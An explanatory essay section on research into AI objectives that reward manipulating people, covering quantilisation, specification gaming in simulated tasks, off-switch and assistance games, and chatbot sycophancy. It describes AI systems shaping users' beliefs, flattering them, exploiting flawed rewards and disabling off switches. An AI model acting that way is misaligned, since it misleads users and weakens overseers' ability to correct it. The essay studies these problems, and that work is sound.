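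### Judging the future by today's values

Hibbard's own solution was to stop the machine from gaining anything by changing people. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a paper from the same year as his admission, proposed a design that works in stages:

1. One system observes people for a fixed period and builds a model of the world, including a model of each person's values. It takes no actions itself. Separate AI systems of roughly human ability talk to people while it watches.
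2. Another system, which does act, uses this model to predict possible futures. It lets a simulation of each person, as that person is today, explore each future and rate it from 0 to 1.
3. It averages the ratings, giving extra weight to improvements for people whose ratings are low, and takes the action that leads to the best result.

This machine would gain nothing by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because it asks a simulation of Bob as he was before. The average also covers only people alive at the start, so the machine has no reason to create new people who are easy to please. Hibbard proved that the observing system would report its model honestly, but he had no such proof for the system that acts. He also acknowledged that a simulated person would be looking at a future rather than living in it.

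Carroll and colleagues analyse a similar goal, in which a person's initial reward function scores everything that follows. They find that it prevents people from changing their minds for good reasons. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine records his values, it will keep him one and draw him back if he starts to doubt. A therapy chatbot built this way would encourage whatever unhealthy habits of thought its client approved of at the first session.

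The goal can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A machine that optimised for his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Hibbard considered having the machine periodically relearn people's values, but he saw risks in letting its goal change. Carroll and colleagues add that relearning may not help someone already stuck, since Bob the believer will ask for more conspiracy theories. They compare eight possible goals, and the table shows what five of them imply for Bob.

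| Whose judgement counts | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Makes him a believer if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob's at the end | Makes him a believer even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him as it found him, believer or not |
| That of one version of Bob, chosen by the designers | Depends on which version they choose |
| Every version of Bob's, with a veto for each | Nothing |

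The last of these goals lets the machine act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as without the machine. This condition often forbids every action. All eight goals turned out either to permit objectionable influence or to be too cautious to be of much use. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly hopeful because, even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends whose wishes change. The comparison is encouraging for a machine with about as much influence as a friend, but less so for one that could rewrite anybody's wishes.

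### Waiting to see how things turn out

Taking later reactions into account can help when immediate ones mislead, but no single time horizon removes every incentive to manipulate. With clickbait, a longer horizon helps. A system that looks only one step ahead will recommend a misleading headline because people click on it, while one that looks further ahead will learn that disappointed users stop trusting its recommendations. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But Bob is safer with a short-sighted system, because the reward lost on the first exposure isn't recovered until the third step.

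Some safety researchers would therefore train systems on shorter-term outcomes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes training in which a system never learns from outcomes beyond a fixed limit, so it has no incentive to develop long-term schemes. It cites experiments in which this kind of training, combined with human approval of each step, prevented language models from cheating over several steps. The method doesn't address flattery that is rewarded within a single answer.

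Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one chatbot mode for life advice that is trained and tested on what happens to users days or weeks later, such as whether they regret a decision, make progress towards a goal or hold more accurate beliefs. They would keep ordinary training for tasks such as coding and summarising, where users can judge an answer at once.

They set out three principles for this mode. Companies should *change the objective* so that later outcomes count as well as immediate approval. They should *give users explicit roles* to choose from: a concierge that does what it is told, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach that challenges them. They should also *avoid paternalism* by having the chatbot explain briefly why it disagrees and letting the user overrule it.

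The main technical obstacle is the *credit-assignment problem*, the difficulty of working out which of many actions led to a delayed result. Suppose someone has 60 conversations with a chatbot over three months and then reports being happier. The cause might be one good answer, all the answers together or a new job. Plentiful signals also tend to have more influence on training, and thumbs-ups are far more common than three-month follow-ups.

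Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply on any one evening. Repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from facing the truth, yet no rating of a single reply would penalise it. They suggest three ways of getting a better signal:

- *Score each reply for qualities that psychologists link to wellbeing*, such as helping the user to live with uncertainty or to consider someone else's point of view. This is cheap, but researchers would have to check that these qualities really lead to better outcomes.
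- *Train a model to predict how things will turn out* from the conversation so far, and use its predictions as rewards along the way. A chatbot that trains hard against the predictions may learn to exploit their errors, as happens with other reward models.
- *Compare whole series of conversations* by how the users fared. This is the most direct method and the most expensive, because somebody has to follow the users up.

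If one style of advice improved wellbeing by a twentieth of a standard deviation, a trial would need roughly 6,300 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily run such a trial. The company would learn which style was better on average, but not which replies had made the difference.

Anderson and colleagues respond to the worry that follow-ups would invade people's privacy by saying that users should have to opt in and that companies should collect as little data as possible. They add that companies already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives and which nobody audits. They argue that the mode is not paternalistic because users choose it, see the reasons for any pushback and can leave, but they concede that default settings and labels can still steer people.

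These are good answers, but the second has a drawback. A mode that people must choose won't reach those who prefer flattery, and in the experiment with three unlabelled chatbots, more than half of the participants preferred the sycophantic one. Delayed reports also still depend on users' own judgement. A user who has ended a good relationship on bad advice may feel no regret, just as the Cambridge-Somerville men remained grateful thirty years later. Rewarding low regret comes close to letting Bob judge at the end, when he is already a believer. Checking whether users' beliefs are accurate, which Anderson and colleagues also propose, would help because accuracy doesn't depend on how users feel about their beliefs.

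### Choosing a good option instead of the best

Another repair keeps the measure but weakens the search for actions that score well on it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises one such method, *quantilisation*, proposed by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. The designers start with a range of actions they broadly trust, such as those a person might take in the same situation, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The system ranks these actions by its goal, keeps a fixed share at the top, such as the best 10%, and picks one of them at random.

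*Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random choice is almost certainly safe, but someone who searches the heap for the most extreme apple may well pick the rotten one.

The method works well in the earlier example of the drug with an enormous smile score. The drug was one option in 10,000 and did 20 units of harm, while other options did half as much good as their smile scores suggested. The table shows what happens when a system chooses at random from different shares of a very long list.

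| Options the system chooses from | Chance of picking the drug | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.01% | 0.00 |
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 0.86 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 1.12 |
| Top 0.1% | 10% | −0.47 |
| The single best | 100% | −20.00 |

Making the list longer doesn't increase the risk for this system, although it did for the system that always took the highest score. Taylor proved that picking from the top 10% causes at most ten times the expected harm of picking from the whole trusted range, and picking from the top 1% causes at most a hundred times as much. Here, the drug causes an average of 0.002 units of harm per choice across the whole range and 0.02 in the top 10%.

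However, the system gives up most of the benefit of searching. If the list had contained no drug, always choosing the best of 10,000 options would have brought a benefit of 1.93, compared with 0.88 for a random choice from the top 10%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* does not expect limits of this kind to be cost-effective, because they restrict everything a system does rather than just the dangerous part. The designers also have to decide what share of the options to keep without knowing how bad the rare ones are. In the table, keeping the top 1% works well, but narrowing it to the top 0.1% gives a bad result.

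The limit applies to each choice separately. MIRI acknowledges that quantilisers do badly at repeated choices and that everything depends on the trusted range.

This dependence on the trusted range is a particular problem when the goal is to please people. People rarely perform surgery on someone's face, so a system that imitates them is unlikely to attempt it, but they often flatter each other. If 5% of the things people say are flattering, and all of them score in the top 10% for smiles, half of the system's remarks will be flattery. Quantilisation therefore protects best against bizarre failures and does little to prevent common ones such as flattery, which chatbots already produce.

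Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studied when the guarantee holds. It needs a proxy that errs mainly by making actions look better than they are. If the proxy can also greatly undervalue good actions, only plain imitation of the human examples comes with a guarantee. Carey then tested the method on three simulated tasks with flawed goals:

- A car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right, so it could do well by staying on the wrong hill.
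- A one-legged robot had to hop forwards but earned reward for leaning forwards, so it could do well by falling over.
- A pinball player earned points, which it could collect indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

In all three tasks, systems that maximised the flawed goal exploited it, and the quantilisers did better than those systems by the true standard. At hopping, a quantiliser that kept only the top 1% of examples also clearly beat systems that simply copied human players. But quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks, including pinball, even though it was the only task to which the mathematical guarantee applied.

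More recent experiments with related methods have also had modest results. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot-control models that generate 75 possible actions and normally take the one with the highest predicted score. Spreading the choice over several high-scoring actions helped a little, but no single setting was best for both safety and task success.

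*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the score of any answer unlike the model's typical ones, since scores are least reliable for such answers. This would probably catch the drug, but it would not catch flattery from a chatbot that flatters people every day.

### Asking before acting

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that the machine should be unsure what its goal is. The repairs described so far instead give it a fixed goal and try to make that goal, or the pursuit of it, less dangerous. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, lists the three principles from Russell's book *Human Compatible*: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from what people do.

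Researchers model this as an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share a payoff, which is how good the result is for the person, but only the person knows what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) examines a simple version, in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to stop it.

In an invented example, a household robot must decide whether to invite a woman's estranged brother to dinner. It estimates a 60% chance that she would be delighted, worth 10 to her, and a 40% chance that she would be upset, worth −10.

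| What the robot does | If she would be delighted (60%) | If she would be upset (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invites him | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks her first | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Asking is best because her answer prevents the bad outcome and still allows the good one. The robot would ask even if it placed no value on politeness, because asking gains it 4 points. If she says no, the robot should become less confident that she would like it to send him a birthday card.

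The advantage depends on her answer being reliable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot can't always trust people to be rational. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever way she feels. Asking is then worth 6 − 10e, so it beats inviting him straight away only if e is below 40%, which is the robot's own chance of being wrong about her. If the robot were 95% sure she would be delighted, it would ask only if her error rate was below 5%, and if it were certain, it would never gain by asking.

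*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing a perfectly rational person never disables its off switch, but that if the person makes mistakes, the robot has to be uncertain before it will leave the switch alone. A machine that is wrongly confident about what makes people happy is therefore dangerous. Williamson's humanoids see no point in asking because they are sure that everyone needs guarding from harm.

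Asking also takes people's time. In *Responsible Personalisation*, a review of robots that adapt to individual users, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) warn that relying on people's input slows a robot down, that people contradict themselves and change their minds, and that nobody knows whether users will keep answering for long. If answering caused the woman more than 4 points' worth of annoyance, the robot would do better to guess.

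A more serious objection is that a machine can influence the answers. The robot might spend a week praising the brother before it asks, raising the chance of her being delighted from 60% to 90%. If the robot counts what she wants at the end of that week, asking is now worth 9 instead of 6, so it has a reason to influence her first. The numbers are the same whether it is healing a family quarrel or pushing her back towards someone who treated her badly. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own examples, in which the same influence can look kind or sinister depending on the story told about it. Hibbard reports that Russell also warns against using AI to engineer people's preferences, but the three principles do not specify which changes a machine may bring about.

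The off-switch results also assume a machine that already has the person's good as its goal and is unsure only about the details. Developers would still have to train such a machine. If they rewarded it whenever people said yes, it might learn to ask leading questions, or to ask when people were tired, because a yes, like a thumbs-up, is only a surface sign that something is good for them.

### What developers promise

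Some developers now say publicly that they want their chatbots to serve users' long-term interests. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The company asks Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, to avoid sycophancy, and not to encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their real interest. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If a user depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the user having other support too.

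This is close to what Anderson and colleagues ask for, though it applies to everyone by default. It also has the same problem as Alice's assistant. Someone who has confided in a chatbot every night for a year may sincerely endorse the habit, and the chatbot may have helped form that opinion.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it judged ChatGPT by whether people got what they came for, not by how long they stayed, and it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. That October, after consulting more than 170 mental-health experts, it reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. This is evidence that a company can change how its chatbot behaves. But the figure is based on OpenAI's own standards for a good reply, so it doesn't measure whether the people who received the answers were any better off.

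Anderson and colleagues want companies to disclose what each mode optimises for and to repeat the same wellbeing tests after every major update. Sharma, McCain and colleagues provided a baseline for Claude by measuring how often conversations risked disempowering users in the month before Anthropic published the constitution. Repeating the measurement on later models would show whether such conversations had become rarer, although other changes to the models could also explain a fall. Researchers would need to follow the users themselves to find out whether their lives were going better.
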